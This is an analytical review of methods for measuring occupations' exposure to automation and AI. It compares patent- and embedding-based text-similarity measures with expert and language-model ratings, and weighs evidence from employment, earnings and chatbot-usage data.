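Researchers in the field had used language processing to turn text into numerical features before the 2022 paper, which says that, to its authors' knowledge, it was the first to do so. Atalay and colleagues had used CBOW vectors to measure tasks in job advertisements by 2019, and Leonid Kogan and colleagues had compared occupations' tasks with the text of patents by 2021. The thesis describes Kogan's work and drops the word "first", but still says that the study introduced embeddings to labor analytics. The paper's narrower claim, to be the first to use this kind of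 graph network for automation risk, may well be correct.

The thesis leaves the 2022 scores, the cut-off and the employment check unchanged, but its later chapters no longer use Word2Vec and Doc2Vec. One chapter is based on *From Occupations to Tasks* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used BERT, the transformer network on which Sentence-BERT is built, to classify individual tasks. Five experts labelled 13,199 tasks from O*NET, ESCO and an Australian database as fully automatable, partly automatable with human involvement, or unlikely to be automated. This gives the model over 100 times as many labels, though they are still expert opinions.

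Under the study's stated rule, a label needed more than three of the five experts' votes. Every sampled task received a label, so at least four experts would have had to agree on every one. That would be surprising for such loosely defined groups, and the study reports no measure of agreement.

On all the tasks together, BERT had an average F1 score of 0.794, compared with 0.772 for the best older neural network and 0.591 for logistic regression. Its lead on individual databases is less certain. For the Australian tasks, the original paper reports a score of 0.8995 for BiLSTM, an older network, which is above BERT's 0.8198. In the thesis's table, BiLSTM's score is only 0.8135, which puts BERT ahead, but the thesis's text still gives the old figure. The new score can't be right either, because an average F1 can't exceed the midpoint of average precision and average recall, which is 0.805 here.

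BERT classified 34% of 19,530 O*NET tasks as fully automatable. In 244 of 974 occupations, or 25.1%, more than half of the tasks were in this group. According to the thesis, the similarity to the earlier 25.3% makes the estimate more robust. But two methods can produce the same total from different occupations, and both totals depend on a chosen cut-off. The occupations that BERT rated most automatable include dishwashers and packaging machine operators, while the 2022 top ten contains no manual jobs.

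Another chapter uses GPT-4o to match job tasks with the tasks that AI researchers test their systems on. Xu compared the resulting exposure index with older measures across 540 occupations. With the other measures held constant, the 2022 scores had a coefficient of 0.0005 and a standard error of 0.033, so they were essentially unrelated to the new index. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the index measures exposure only to AI, while the 2022 labels covered automation of any kind.

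## How is exposure measured by comparing job tasks with descriptions of technology?

Exposure ratings, and models trained on them, start from someone's judgment of what machines can do. Other measures instead use text about the technology, usually patents. They count an occupation as exposed if descriptions of new inventions resemble descriptions of its tasks. Because patents are dated, researchers can also track exposure year by year rather than rely on one panel of experts at one time.

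These measures depend on the assumption that a technology will affect work described in similar words. Many studies also assume that the technology will replace the worker.

### Counting shared verb–noun pairs

The economist Michael Webb developed one of the best-known versions in 2020. *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (Meindl, Frank and Mendonça, 2021) describes his method. Webb extracts verb-noun pairs from patent titles and O*NET tasks. The doctor's task "diagnose a patient's condition" becomes "diagnose condition". A patent title might contain "diagnose disease" instead, so Webb uses a hierarchy of word meanings to replace specific words with more general ones. Both pairs then become "diagnose state" and count as a match.

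For AI, Webb collected 8,000 pairs from 16,400 patents, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*. The more often a pair occurs in the patents, the more it adds to the exposure of occupations with that pair in their tasks. If each task has one pair, an occupation's exposure is

E = Σ_k w_k × f_k,

where f_k is the share of all the patents' pairs that match task k, and w_k is the task's weight in the occupation, based on O*NET's ratings. The weights add up to one.

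Suppose, with invented numbers, that "diagnose state" accounts for 40 of every 8,000 pairs in the patents, or 0.5%. The doctor's only other task, supervising assistants, matches 4 of every 8,000, or 0.05%. If diagnosis has a weight of 0.6 and supervision 0.4, the doctor's exposure is 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 0.05% = 0.32%.

This number means little on its own, so researchers usually convert it to a percentile, which only ranks occupations. The highest-ranked occupation would score close to 100 even if the patents covered only a tenth of its work. Percentiles are easy to mistake for the share of tasks covered. Özgul, Fregin and colleagues (2024), for example, write in *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* that a score of 100 would mean that the patents cover all of an occupation's tasks.

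Webb calculated separate scores for robots, software and AI. When Özgul and colleagues applied them to German workers, exposure to robots was highest in low-wage jobs, exposure to software in middle-wage jobs and exposure to AI in high-wage jobs. Webb's scores therefore distinguish between technologies, while Felten and colleagues' index hardly does.

However, the pairs leave out most of the context. Diagnosing a patient's condition and diagnosing a machine's condition give the same pair, so a patent on engine sensors could raise doctors' measured exposure.

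### Breakthrough patents and workers' earnings

Word vectors let researchers use the whole text of a patent. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) compared patents with job tasks this way in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, then followed the earnings of workers whose tasks the patents resembled.

They used only "breakthrough" patents, which they identified with a method by Bryan Kelly and colleagues. A breakthrough differs in wording from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests it was new and influential. Patents in the top 10% on this combined measure count as breakthroughs. One example is Jeff Bezos's patent on one-click buying.

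Kogan and colleagues took task descriptions from the DOT, represented each patent and task as a TF-IDF-weighted average of GloVe vectors, and calculated the cosine similarity between patents and tasks. They removed year-to-year differences in the scores because patents have become longer and more technical. They also used the 80th-percentile adjustment, which sets most scores to zero.

Before comparing job tasks with patents, Kogan and colleagues had GPT-4 classify every task as routine, nonroutine or mixed. The prompt defined routine tasks much as Autor, Levy and Murnane had. According to their slides, GPT-4 classified 62% of tasks as routine, 15% as nonroutine and 22% as mixed. Kogan and colleagues counted the mixed tasks as nonroutine. Each occupation then had one text for its routine tasks and another for its nonroutine tasks, and each patent had a similarity score with both.

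Kogan and colleagues treat technology related to routine tasks as labor-saving and technology related to nonroutine tasks as labor-augmenting, meaning that it makes workers more productive. In outline, the two exposures are

- labor-saving exposure = θ × Σ_b ρ_R(b)
- labor-augmenting exposure = (1 − θ) × Σ_b ρ_N(b).

θ is the share of the occupation's tasks that are routine. ρ_R(b) and ρ_N(b) are the adjusted similarities of patent b to the routine and nonroutine tasks, and the sums cover the breakthrough patents of one period. Suppose that 60% of an occupation's tasks are routine and that three patents appear in a year. Their similarities are 0, 0.2 and 0.5 for the routine tasks and 0.1, 0 and 0.3 for the nonroutine ones. Labor-saving exposure is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and labor-augmenting exposure is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

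These sums rise only when related inventions appear, whereas an occupation's routine share, the older measure, stays the same whether or not anyone invents a machine for its tasks. The sums also differ between industries, because firms in one industry may patent bookkeeping technology while firms in another don't.

The model behind the measure shows why routine and nonroutine tasks need separate treatment. When better technology makes the capital used in a task cheaper, the direct effect on workers' pay is proportional to

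(ψ − ν) / (ν + ζ).

Here ν measures how easily capital can replace labor in the task, ψ how strongly demand for the task's output rises when it becomes cheaper, and ζ how readily workers move into the task when it pays more. If ψ and ζ both equal 1, pay falls for a task with ν = 3, since (1 − 3)/(3 + 1) = −0.5, but rises for a task with ν = 0.5, since (1 − 0.5)/(0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.33. The same improvement in technology can therefore lower or raise pay depending on these three quantities, which text similarity does not measure.

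Kogan and colleagues tested the measure on US Social Security earnings records from 1978 to 2016, linked to census surveys that recorded workers' occupations. This let them identify people's occupations before a technology appeared and follow them even if they later changed jobs. In effect, they compared similar workers whose industries had produced different amounts of technology related to the workers' tasks. They controlled separately for other changes in each industry and each occupation in a given year.

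Workers with more labor-saving exposure later earned less. The losses affected blue-collar and white-collar workers, with and without college degrees, and didn't depend on age. More than half of the average loss came from workers who changed employers and took a large cut in earnings at the same time, most of whom had probably lost their jobs.

In occupations exposed to labor-augmenting technology, total pay rose, mainly because employment grew, and newcomers earned more. But existing workers lost some earnings, especially older and better-paid ones. Kogan and colleagues conclude that new tools can make experience with the old ones less valuable.

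They also found that workers elsewhere in an innovating industry tended to earn more, even if the new technology had little to do with their tasks. Adding up exposed workers' losses would therefore overstate the loss to workers overall.

### Matching tasks one at a time

Kogan and colleagues combine many tasks into one text, which can hide the smaller parts of a job. Meindl and colleagues give the example of a barber, whose combined task list contains "hair", "shampoo" and "lotion" many times. The closest patents will therefore probably be for hair-care products. Patents related to selling or bookkeeping, which barbers also do, would rank far below them.

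Meindl and colleagues therefore compared patents with individual O*NET tasks. Their study is more recent than the first version of Kogan's, but it also uses fixed word vectors rather than a sentence encoder. They used one set of fastText vectors trained on web pages and another set of vectors trained on five million patents. To compare two texts, they combined the words' TF-IDF weights with a table of the similarity between each pair of words.

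Single task statements are too short for this method to work well, because one word can dominate the match. For example, the task "develop engineering specifications or cost estimates for automotive design concepts" might match a patent for a cost-efficient car design. To reduce such errors, Meindl and colleagues added the text of other tasks in the same O*NET work activity, which in this example is estimating costs, and repeated the original task's words to give them more weight. They also deleted phrases about tools, such as "using programmable logic controllers", so that the search would find any technology for the activity.

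They compared the results with the abstracts of 15.3 million patents filed from 1970 to 2020. The average similarity using the fastText vectors was only 0.020, and they kept matches above 0.197, nine standard deviations above that average. Even so, 74% of the patents matched at least one task, and a typical task matched about 32,000 patents, most of which can't be inventions that would do the task.

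The exposure score counts only patents for digital technologies such as machine learning, connected devices and 3D modeling, which the study calls the fourth industrial revolution. An occupation's score is the average of the logarithm of the number of matching patents for each task, weighted by O*NET's importance ratings. The logarithm keeps a task with 500,000 patents from dominating the average. Information technology occupations averaged 5.42, while construction and architecture occupations averaged 3.82.

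Meindl and colleagues tried patents from several years to see which best predicted job growth from 2012 to 2018, and found that patents from 1992 did. Occupations with higher exposure tended to grow more slowly, but exposure alone explained less than 3% of the variation in growth across 704 occupations. Even this figure may be too high, because they chose the year after seeing the results.

### What sentence encoders changed

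Until recently, long computing times were a reason to avoid models that take account of context. In 2022, Seegmiller and colleagues could compare about 10 million patents with 700 occupations in minutes using GloVe, but they estimated that the same comparison would take several months with BERT.

Short texts and smaller encoders have made the calculation much easier. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, compared 17,951 O*NET tasks with 887,568 descriptions of what people have set up AI agents to do. An agent is a program, here based on a language model, that carries out work in several steps. Its users can write instruction files for particular kinds of work, and many publish them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. (The files are called "skills", but they describe procedures for software, not workers' abilities.)

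Lee and colleagues started with 3.8 million files collected in July 2026. They removed files they couldn't retrieve, very short descriptions, descriptions in other languages and duplicates, and used GPT-4o-mini to remove descriptions unrelated to work. They then used a small version of Sentence-BERT to convert each remaining description and each task into a vector with 384 entries. Unlike Meindl and colleagues, they didn't need to add text from related tasks to each task statement.

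Their Agentic Adoption Index for occupation j is

AAI_j = Σ_t w_jt × (1/|S|) × Σ_s cos(t, s),

where w_jt is the importance weight of task t, the weights add up to one, and S is the set of all the files. Computer programmers have the highest score, 0.191, and oral and maxillofacial surgeons the lowest, 0.041. Repeating the calculation with a larger encoder gave scores that correlated at 0.91 with the originals, so the choice between these two encoders matters little.

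The averaging is a bigger problem. All the vectors have length one, so each cosine is a dot product, and the average of many dot products equals the dot product with the average vector. The formula therefore simplifies to

AAI_j = (Σ_t w_jt × v_t) · v̄,

where v_t is the vector of task t and v̄ is the average vector of all the files. The nearly 16 billion comparisons reduce to one per occupation, between its average task and the average file.

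The index therefore doesn't measure whether anyone has built an agent for a task. Suppose 50 of 1,000 files do exactly what one task requires and have a similarity of 0.9 with it, while the other 950 have a similarity of 0.05. The task's average is (50 × 0.9 + 950 × 0.05)/1,000 = 0.09. Another task has a similarity of 0.15 with every file, though none can do it. Its average is 0.15, so it looks more "adopted" than the first. Counting the files above a high cutoff, as Meindl and colleagues did with patents, would be closer to what the index is meant to measure.

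This may help explain why the index has a rank correlation of 0.56 with a language model's ratings of what AI could learn to do, but only 0.26 with a measure of how people actually use the chatbot Claude. Lee and colleagues suggest that people take the trouble to configure an agent only where the technology works reliably. Alternatively, the index may mostly measure how much an occupation's task descriptions resemble writing about software and information.

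They also found that the index rises with wages among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, and falls with wages among those that require a master's or more. They suggest that highly paid professionals may do work that is hard to specify in advance, or may choose not to automate it. But the 20 lowest-scoring occupations include dentists, prosthodontists, podiatrists, dermatologists and oral surgeons, and much of their work is physical, so a file of written instructions can't do it. The index may therefore fall with wages among occupations that require a master's or more partly because many of the best-paid ones are in medicine.

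### What a match can mean

Encoders represent meaning better than word counts do, but two texts can be about the same activity even if the technology doesn't replace the worker. The patents that Seegmiller and colleagues and Meindl and colleagues present as good matches illustrate this. The last column is an interpretation based on the titles.

| Occupation or task | Closely matching patent | Probable relationship |
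|---|---|---|
| Railroad conductors | Automatic train control system and method | Replaces some of the work |
| Communicating research findings | A system for joint research on the internet | Helps the worker |
| Using catheters and tracheotomy tubes | Fast trachea incising device | The worker operates it |
| Automotive mechanics | Metal wheel for vehicles (1922) | The worker repairs it |
| Using catheters and tracheotomy tubes | Electrocardiography on freely moving animals | Almost none |

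A better wheel doesn't repair cars, and it creates work for mechanics if it helps sell more cars. The trachea device has a similarity of 0.42 with its task and the animal device has 0.40, so the score hardly separates a relevant tool from an irrelevant one.

Meindl and colleagues found that "thread wire or cable through ducts or conduits" was among the activities with the most matching patents. Many patents mention wires and cables, but probably few describe a machine that pulls cable through a building. A high count may just mean that a worker handles things that patents often mention.

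Task lists add to the problem when they mention the technology itself. When a new machine becomes common, O*NET can add operating it to its users' tasks. Patents for the machine will then closely match those tasks because the technology is already part of the job. Deleting phrases that begin with "using" removes some of these matches, but not those for tasks that consist of operating the machine.

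The opposite error occurs when a machine takes over a task completely. The task eventually disappears from the job's task list, so the patent for the machine no longer matches anything on it. Meindl and colleagues note that Webb compared patents with O*NET's 2017 task descriptions to study employment from 1980 to 2010. Using recent task lists to study earlier decades may therefore miss some of the tasks that machines took over completely.

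In the records of about 3 million German workers, Özgul and colleagues found little sign that exposed workers lost pay or jobs, as they would tend to if high similarity usually meant replacement. From 2012 to 2019, a one standard deviation increase in Webb's AI exposure was associated with about 2.3 percentage points more wage growth. In their most detailed comparison, the probability of leaving for a marginal job, unemployment or inactivity differed by less than 0.01 points.

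This is hard to reconcile with reading the score as the share of work that machines are about to take over. It doesn't prove that AI raised wages, since demand for the same occupations may have grown for other reasons, and few firms used AI in those years.

### Patents are not adoption

Meindl and colleagues say their measure, unlike ratings of what might be possible, reflects how far technology has actually spread. Patents can't show this, because a patent office requires an invention to be new and useful but doesn't require that anyone buy it. The study's own results also suggest this limitation, since the patents most closely related to job growth were 20 years old when the period began.

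The breakthrough method excludes many patents that had little influence on later ones, but it involves a long delay. Kogan and colleagues use a version that compares each patent with those of the following five years, so nobody can fully score a patent from 2026 until 2031. The method suits historical research but is too slow to track AI.

Patents also describe some fields much more fully than others. Chemistry and biotechnology patents matched few occupations in Meindl and colleagues' data because they mostly describe formulas and materials instead of activities. A new drug could change what nurses do even if its patent shares few words with their tasks. Lawyers and compliance officers have many tasks with few relevant patents. The interpersonal share of occupational tasks related to patents grew from almost nothing in the nineteenth century to only about 5% by 2010, according to NBER's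 *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*. Inventors may have produced little technology for dealing with people, or they may describe it in terms of screens and networks.

The GitHub files are more direct evidence of use than patents are, because somebody wrote each one to make an agent do something. But people can publish a file without relying on it, and most workers never publish anything on GitHub. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the files over-represent technically skilled early adopters.

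Using survey data, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do* that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in generative AI adoption between occupations and tasks. In most occupations where some workers use generative AI, fewer than half do.

### Separating replacement from assistance

Kogan and colleagues didn't always try to distinguish between kinds of technology. In a July 2022 draft, *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, they wrote that their single similarity score "primarily identifies labor-saving innovations". In another version of the abstract, they wrote that the score also seems to pick up technologies requiring skills that current workers lack. The later division into routine and nonroutine tasks matters because the similarity score alone couldn't show which kind of technology a given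 patent described.

The best evidence for that division is employment data, which Kogan and colleagues didn't use to classify the tasks. Employment in the affected occupations and industries fell when labor-saving exposure rose and grew when labor-augmenting exposure rose. The researchers got similar estimates when they predicted exposure from earlier breakthroughs in related fields, which makes it less likely that labor-market changes were driving the patents.

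They also divided tasks by how much experience they require. GPT-4 classified 61% of tasks as needing little experience, including 81% of the routine tasks. The two divisions overlap so much that they are not fully independent checks on each other.

Hindsight may affect GPT-4's labels, and the employment results can't rule this out. The model learned from text written after most of the period under study, so it may label a task routine partly because that text describes machines taking over the task. The labels would then partly reflect the outcome they are supposed to predict. The share of an occupation's tasks that GPT-4 labeled routine has a correlation of 0.81 with Acemoglu and Autor's index, which suggests that hindsight doesn't fully explain the labels, but that index also comes from a later period than many of the patents.

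More seriously, routineness is a poor guide to what software that learns from examples can do. The method would count a patent for a language model that drafts contracts as labor-augmenting, even if the model does the whole task alone, because drafting contracts is nonroutine. The division worked for the technology of 1980 to 2016, but that is weak evidence that it will work for current AI.

Other researchers have looked for the difference in the patents instead of the tasks. Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann identified patents that describe automation and linked each one to the industries that use it. They found that automation patents raised employment overall, while Webb found that employment fell in the occupations most exposed to robots and software. Both results can be correct, since automation may reduce jobs in some occupations and create them in others. But a label such as "automation"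 applies to the whole patent, even though one invention can replace a typist and help an editor.

In 2022, David Autor and colleagues instead used different texts to measure whether technology replaces or assists workers. They adapted Kogan and colleagues' method to measure labor-augmenting technology by comparing patents with the job descriptions that people write on census forms. This avoids having to decide which tasks are routine, but it still assumes that similarity to task lists indicates replacement and similarity to the census descriptions indicates assistance.

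Even if every task were labeled correctly, the labels wouldn't be enough to predict what happens to an occupation. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which took over most of what operators did, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The economists can use the time they save for research, so demand for them may not fall.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025) builds this into a measure of AI exposure that varies by task, firm and year from 2010 to 2023. It uses both the average exposure of an occupation's tasks and how concentrated that exposure is. Suppose two occupations have four tasks each. In one, every task has an exposure of 0.2. In the other, one task has an exposure of 0.8 and the rest have none. Both average 0.2, but only workers in the second can move to unexposed tasks. Averaging an occupation's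 tasks into one vector hides this difference. In the study, higher average exposure reduced firms' demand for an occupation, while concentration in a few tasks offset some of the loss.

In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) conclude that it remains unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers. Measures based on text cannot resolve this on their own, because similarity shows only which tasks a technology is about. To find out how the technology affects those tasks, researchers need evidence from employment, earnings or the workplace.

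## Do embedding-based measures capture automation exposure better than expert ratings?

Researchers would have to test embeddings and expert ratings against the same outcome to learn which comes closer to an occupation's true exposure. None of the studies described below does this with Word2Vec or Doc2Vec. The 112-occupation classifier used both, but its main test was agreement with expert labels, which can't show that embeddings are more accurate than experts. Studies of patent text and sentence encoders come closer to a direct comparison, and they give little reason to think that embeddings capture exposure to current AI better than ratings do.

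### What a fair test needs

A fair test would give both measures the same descriptions of the same occupations, because the choice of description can change a score a lot. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, had eight language models estimate how much of each task in UK Civil Service job advertisements current AI could do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for economists was 0.39 based on 2,818 advertisements, 0.53 based on O*NET's 13 tasks for economists, and 0.61 based on the 12 tasks in the international classification of occupations. If a study embedded advertisements but rated O*NET tasks, nobody could tell whether a difference in scores came from the method or from the text.

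Both measures also have to refer to the same technology at the same time. When Ledingham and colleagues rescored 10,000 advertisements with older versions of two of their models, the average task score fell by about 0.1. The ranking of jobs changed too. Scores from the old and new versions had a correlation of 0.54 for Meta's Llama and 0.36 for Amazon's Nova, compared with 0.68 between two current models from different companies. A patent measure from 2020 and a rating from 2023 can therefore disagree even if both were right when they came out.

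The criterion for comparing the two measures has to share no data with either of them. O*NET's ratings can't be used to judge occ2vec, because its vectors contain those ratings. Exposure should also change the criterion in a known direction. This rules out wage levels, because nobody knows in advance whether the most exposed occupations pay more or less than others.

### How closely the measures agree

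Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared seven measures across up to 872 occupations. Five come from Frey and Osborne, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Webb, Felten and colleagues, and Eloundou and colleagues. The other two use records of what people ask chatbots to do. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory built one from conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. Steele and Cruz built the other from Claude and ChatGPT queries.

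Steele and Cruz estimated exposure from use by assuming it was 80% for the tasks with the most Claude queries, 50% to 70% for the next groups, and 5% for the 85% of tasks with no queries. They lowered exposure to 40% for some tasks in which people mostly worked alongside Claude. An occupation with one task at 80% and nine at 5% would score 12.5%. They then averaged each occupation's score with one based on ChatGPT query data, which were available only for 41 broad activities.

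The two usage measures have a correlation of 0.89, largely because they share a source. Felten's and Eloundou's measures also agree fairly well, although Felten's is based on crowd workers' answers about 52 abilities and Eloundou's on GPT-4's answers about 19,000 tasks. Webb's patent scores correlate weakly with most of the ratings. Frey and Osborne's probabilities and Brynjolfsson's suitability scores also correlate weakly with each other, even though both come from human judgment. The differences between the measures depend more on how old they are and what they measure than on whether they use text or ratings.

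None of the seven measures uses embeddings. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues included one that does, in which Septiandri and colleagues used the transformer BERT in 2024 to compare patents with task descriptions. The table gives each measure's correlation with the logarithm of median wages, along with an occupation from the top of its ranking.

| Measure | Source of the scores | Correlation with wages | One of the most exposed occupations |
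|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Expert labels | −0.56 | Data entry keyers |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Crowd workers | −0.07 | Concierges |
| Webb | Word pairs in patents | 0.27 | Marine engineers |
| Felten and colleagues | Crowd workers and O*NET abilities | 0.54 | Genetic counselors |
| Eloundou and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.42 | Survey researchers |
| Septiandri and colleagues | Patent embeddings | 0.18 | Cardiovascular technologists |

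The correlations show that a retraining program based on Frey and Osborne's measure would go mainly to low-paid workers and one based on Felten's would go mainly to well-paid workers, but they don't show which program would be right.

The five occupations with the highest scores on the embedding measure are cardiovascular technologists, sound engineering technicians, nuclear medicine technologists, air traffic controllers and MRI technologists. All of them work with complex equipment, which is consistent with the idea that similarity to patents often identifies the people who operate a machine, as it did for the trachea device in the previous section. Ratings can produce odd results too, such as Duckworth and colleagues' high score for air traffic controllers.

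Steele and Cruz deal with the disagreement by averaging five of the measures. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the measures share, and all five use O*NET. It also combines scores for different things, so if one score measures what inventors patent and another measures what people type into a chatbot, the average doesn't measure either one.

### Why low agreement doesn't show which measure is wrong

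Ledingham and colleagues extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 Civil Service vacancies and compared an embedding score for each task with the average of the eight models' ratings. To compute the score, they took 680 O*NET tasks for which people commonly use Claude, according to Anthropic's data, and used a sentence encoder to turn these and the Civil Service tasks into vectors. Each Civil Service task's score was its cosine similarity to the closest of the 680. The correlation between this score and the models' average rating was 0.284 for single tasks and 0.386 for whole vacancies.

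The embedding score therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in task ratings and 15% of the variation in vacancy ratings. The two measures are still positively related, and tasks in the top tenth for similarity had ratings 44% higher on average than tasks in the bottom tenth.

The correlation of 0.284 between the two measures doesn't show which is more accurate. Ledingham and colleagues take the positive correlation as support for their ratings, but a reader who trusted embeddings more could take its small size as evidence against the ratings. If the two measures' errors are unrelated, one measure could have a correlation of about 0.95 with true exposure and the other about 0.30, and the correlation between them would be the same whichever was more accurate.

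The models estimated how much of a task AI could do, while the embedding score measures how close the task is to something people already use Claude for. "Write a briefing for ministers" and "brief ministers in person" would probably get similar vectors, although a chatbot can do only the first. The embedding score also ignores how often people use Claude for the closest task.

Comparing the models' ratings with people's is a better test. Fifteen specialists in AI tools for the Civil Service scored 71 tasks from 10 roles, using the same rubric as the models. The models' average rating had a correlation of 0.89 with the specialists' average. Ledingham and colleagues then repeatedly split the specialists into groups of eight and seven. On average, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the group of seven's, and the group of eight's had a correlation of 0.89, so on these tasks the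 models agreed with a panel of specialists almost as well as a second panel did.

This suggests that most of the gap between the embedding score and the models arises because the embedding score doesn't measure what experts mean by exposure. It doesn't prove that the experts are right, because they disagreed a good deal with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and the shared rubric could lead people and models into the same mistakes. The sample is also small, and the article's main text compares the embedding score only with the models, not with the specialists.

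### Employment and pay as the criterion

The closest study to a direct comparison of text-based measures and ratings is a 2022 analysis of US job advertisements by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Pascual Restrepo. It applied Webb's patent scores, Felten's index and Brynjolfsson's suitability scores to the same advertisements from 2010 to 2018. Firms with high exposure on these measures posted more AI-related jobs and fewer other jobs. According to Steele and Cruz, Felten's index predicted growth in AI-related postings somewhat better than the other two.

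A rating therefore outperformed a text measure, but one rating also outperformed another. Webb's method counts word pairs instead of using embeddings, so its weaker result may not apply to encoders. The outcome is also indirect, because advertisements for machine learning engineers show that a firm is adopting AI but not which of its existing workers' tasks the AI can do. The data end four years before ChatGPT's release.

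More recent tests have mostly used ratings alone. Ledingham and colleagues followed monthly recruitment for 949 occupations, each a combination of department, profession and grade. They measured each occupation's exposure from advertisements posted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then estimated whether recruitment changed more where exposure was higher. In the first year the relationship was weak. In the second, an occupation with the typical three postings a month had about 10.4% fewer postings than it would have had if its exposure were one standard deviation lower. The relationship remained statistically significant through March 2026.

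This is useful evidence because recruitment decisions played no part in the ratings. But the ratings came from models released in 2025 and 2026, whose training text may have included reports of which jobs employers were already cutting. An embedding score from an older encoder would have less of this problem. The main analysis doesn't include the embedding score, so it doesn't test whether that score would have predicted recruitment as well.

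In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined Eloundou's ratings and Claude usage data with US payroll records. Steele and Cruz report that they found employment fell by up to 13% among younger workers in the occupations where AI could take over the most tasks. Other economists doubt that AI is the main cause. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied job postings and new hires in four countries from 2017 to 2025, and found that remote work explains the fall in entry-level employment better than AI does.

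In their data, whether a job can be done remotely has a correlation of 0.7 with whether generative AI can do it. This is a problem for ranking exposure measures by how well they predict employment, because a score that only separated desk jobs from manual jobs would pick up part of the effect of remote work and could look like a good measure of AI exposure. Most of the embedding measures and most of the recent ratings make this separation.

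Embedding measures have also predicted labor-market outcomes. Kogan and colleagues found that workers' earnings fell after the appearance of breakthrough patents that resembled their routine tasks. But their data run from 1978 to 2016, while the recent tests of expert ratings begin with ChatGPT. Comparing these results can't show which method is better, because one concerns the factory and office technology of the 1990s and the other concerns chatbots.

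Researchers also use exposure indices to predict unemployment, as in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro, 2025). Unemployment would be a good criterion because neither patents nor raters determine it. Such predictions would help to choose between text-based measures and expert ratings only if both were used to predict unemployment for the same workers, with remote work and the business cycle held constant.

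### Observed AI use as the criterion

Records of what people do with AI reflect exposure more directly than employment does, because fewer other factors intervene. Mouchel and colleagues used such records in *Who Counts as Exposed?* They had seven openly available language models rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET with an updated version of Eloundou's rubric, then compared the results with the original GPT-4 ratings from 2023. Neither set of ratings is an embedding-based measure, since the study used embeddings only to find passages for the models to read.

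The design has four versions, with or without context and with or without calibration. Every model receives the task, the occupation and the rubric. In the versions with context, it also receives up to five passages from news and research, six O*NET scores for working conditions, and instructions to split the task into steps and base the label on the step that takes the most time. The seven models count equally in the average unless it is calibrated, in which case they get unequal weights chosen to make the average fit records of Claude use.

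Anthropic's usage score for a task is

usage = [at least 100 observations] × [benchmark score of at least 0.5] × a.

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The factor a lies between 0.5 and 1, and is higher when people hand the task over to Claude than when they work on it with Claude. Because of the second bracket, a task that GPT-4 rated as unexposed in 2023 has a usage score of zero even if thousands of people use Claude for it. The usage score therefore depends partly on the benchmark it is supposed to test.

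The table gives the results for 3,391 tasks that were not used in the calibration. The first two columns of numbers show the probability that a randomly chosen task with recorded use scores higher than a randomly chosen task without it, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows the correlation with Anthropic's usage scores for 756 occupations.

| Ratings | All tasks | Tasks the benchmark rates as exposed | Occupations |
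|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (GPT-4, 2023) | 0.766 | 0.543 | 0.640 |
| Seven models, no context, equal weights | 0.813 | 0.653 | 0.602 |
| Seven models, no context, calibrated | 0.821 | 0.670 | 0.635 |
| Seven models, context, equal weights | 0.797 | 0.642 | 0.662 |
| Seven models, context, calibrated | 0.791 | 0.642 | 0.686 |

The benchmark's 0.766 looks respectable until one works out where it comes from. Of the 3,391 tasks, 257 have recorded use and 3,134 don't. The benchmark rates 1,528 of those 3,134 as unexposed, and because of the filter, every task with recorded use must score higher than all of them. That makes 48.8% of the comparisons correct automatically. For the remaining 51.2%, the benchmark is right 54.3% of the time, so

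0.488 × 1 + 0.512 × 0.543 = 0.766.

The benchmark would still have scored 0.744 with random guesses among the tasks it rates as exposed. It separates exposed from unexposed tasks partly by definition, and it hardly predicts which exposed tasks people use Claude for.

The seven models did better than the benchmark even though the filter favored the benchmark. Part of their lead on all tasks comes from finer scores. The benchmark has only three possible values and therefore many ties, while an average of seven models has many values. When Mouchel and colleagues rounded the averages to the same three values, the lead on all tasks was no longer statistically significant. Among the tasks that the benchmark rates as exposed, a smaller lead remained, at 0.598 to 0.639 against 0.543. The new ratings also differ from the old ones in rubric, models and prompt, so the result doesn't show which change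 helped.

The passages that embeddings retrieved didn't improve the ranking of tasks. Adding context lowered the all-task figure by 0.015 without calibration and by 0.030 with it, and only the second drop was statistically significant. Context did raise the correlation for occupations, by 0.059 without calibration and 0.051 with it. Its main effect was to lower the models' average task score, from 0.465 to 0.311 before calibration. Because the models received the passages, the working conditions and the instructions together, the passages may have contributed little to these changes.

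In a different study, Lee and colleagues' embedding-based index, which compares tasks with files that configure AI agents, had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with a measure of Claude use. All five sets of ratings above reached about 0.70 with Anthropic's occupation scores. This is the largest gap in favor of ratings, but it exaggerates the difference between the methods. The filter raises the benchmark's correlation, and probably that of other ratings made with a similar rubric. Lee's index also averages over every file, which may explain its poor result better than any weakness of encoders.

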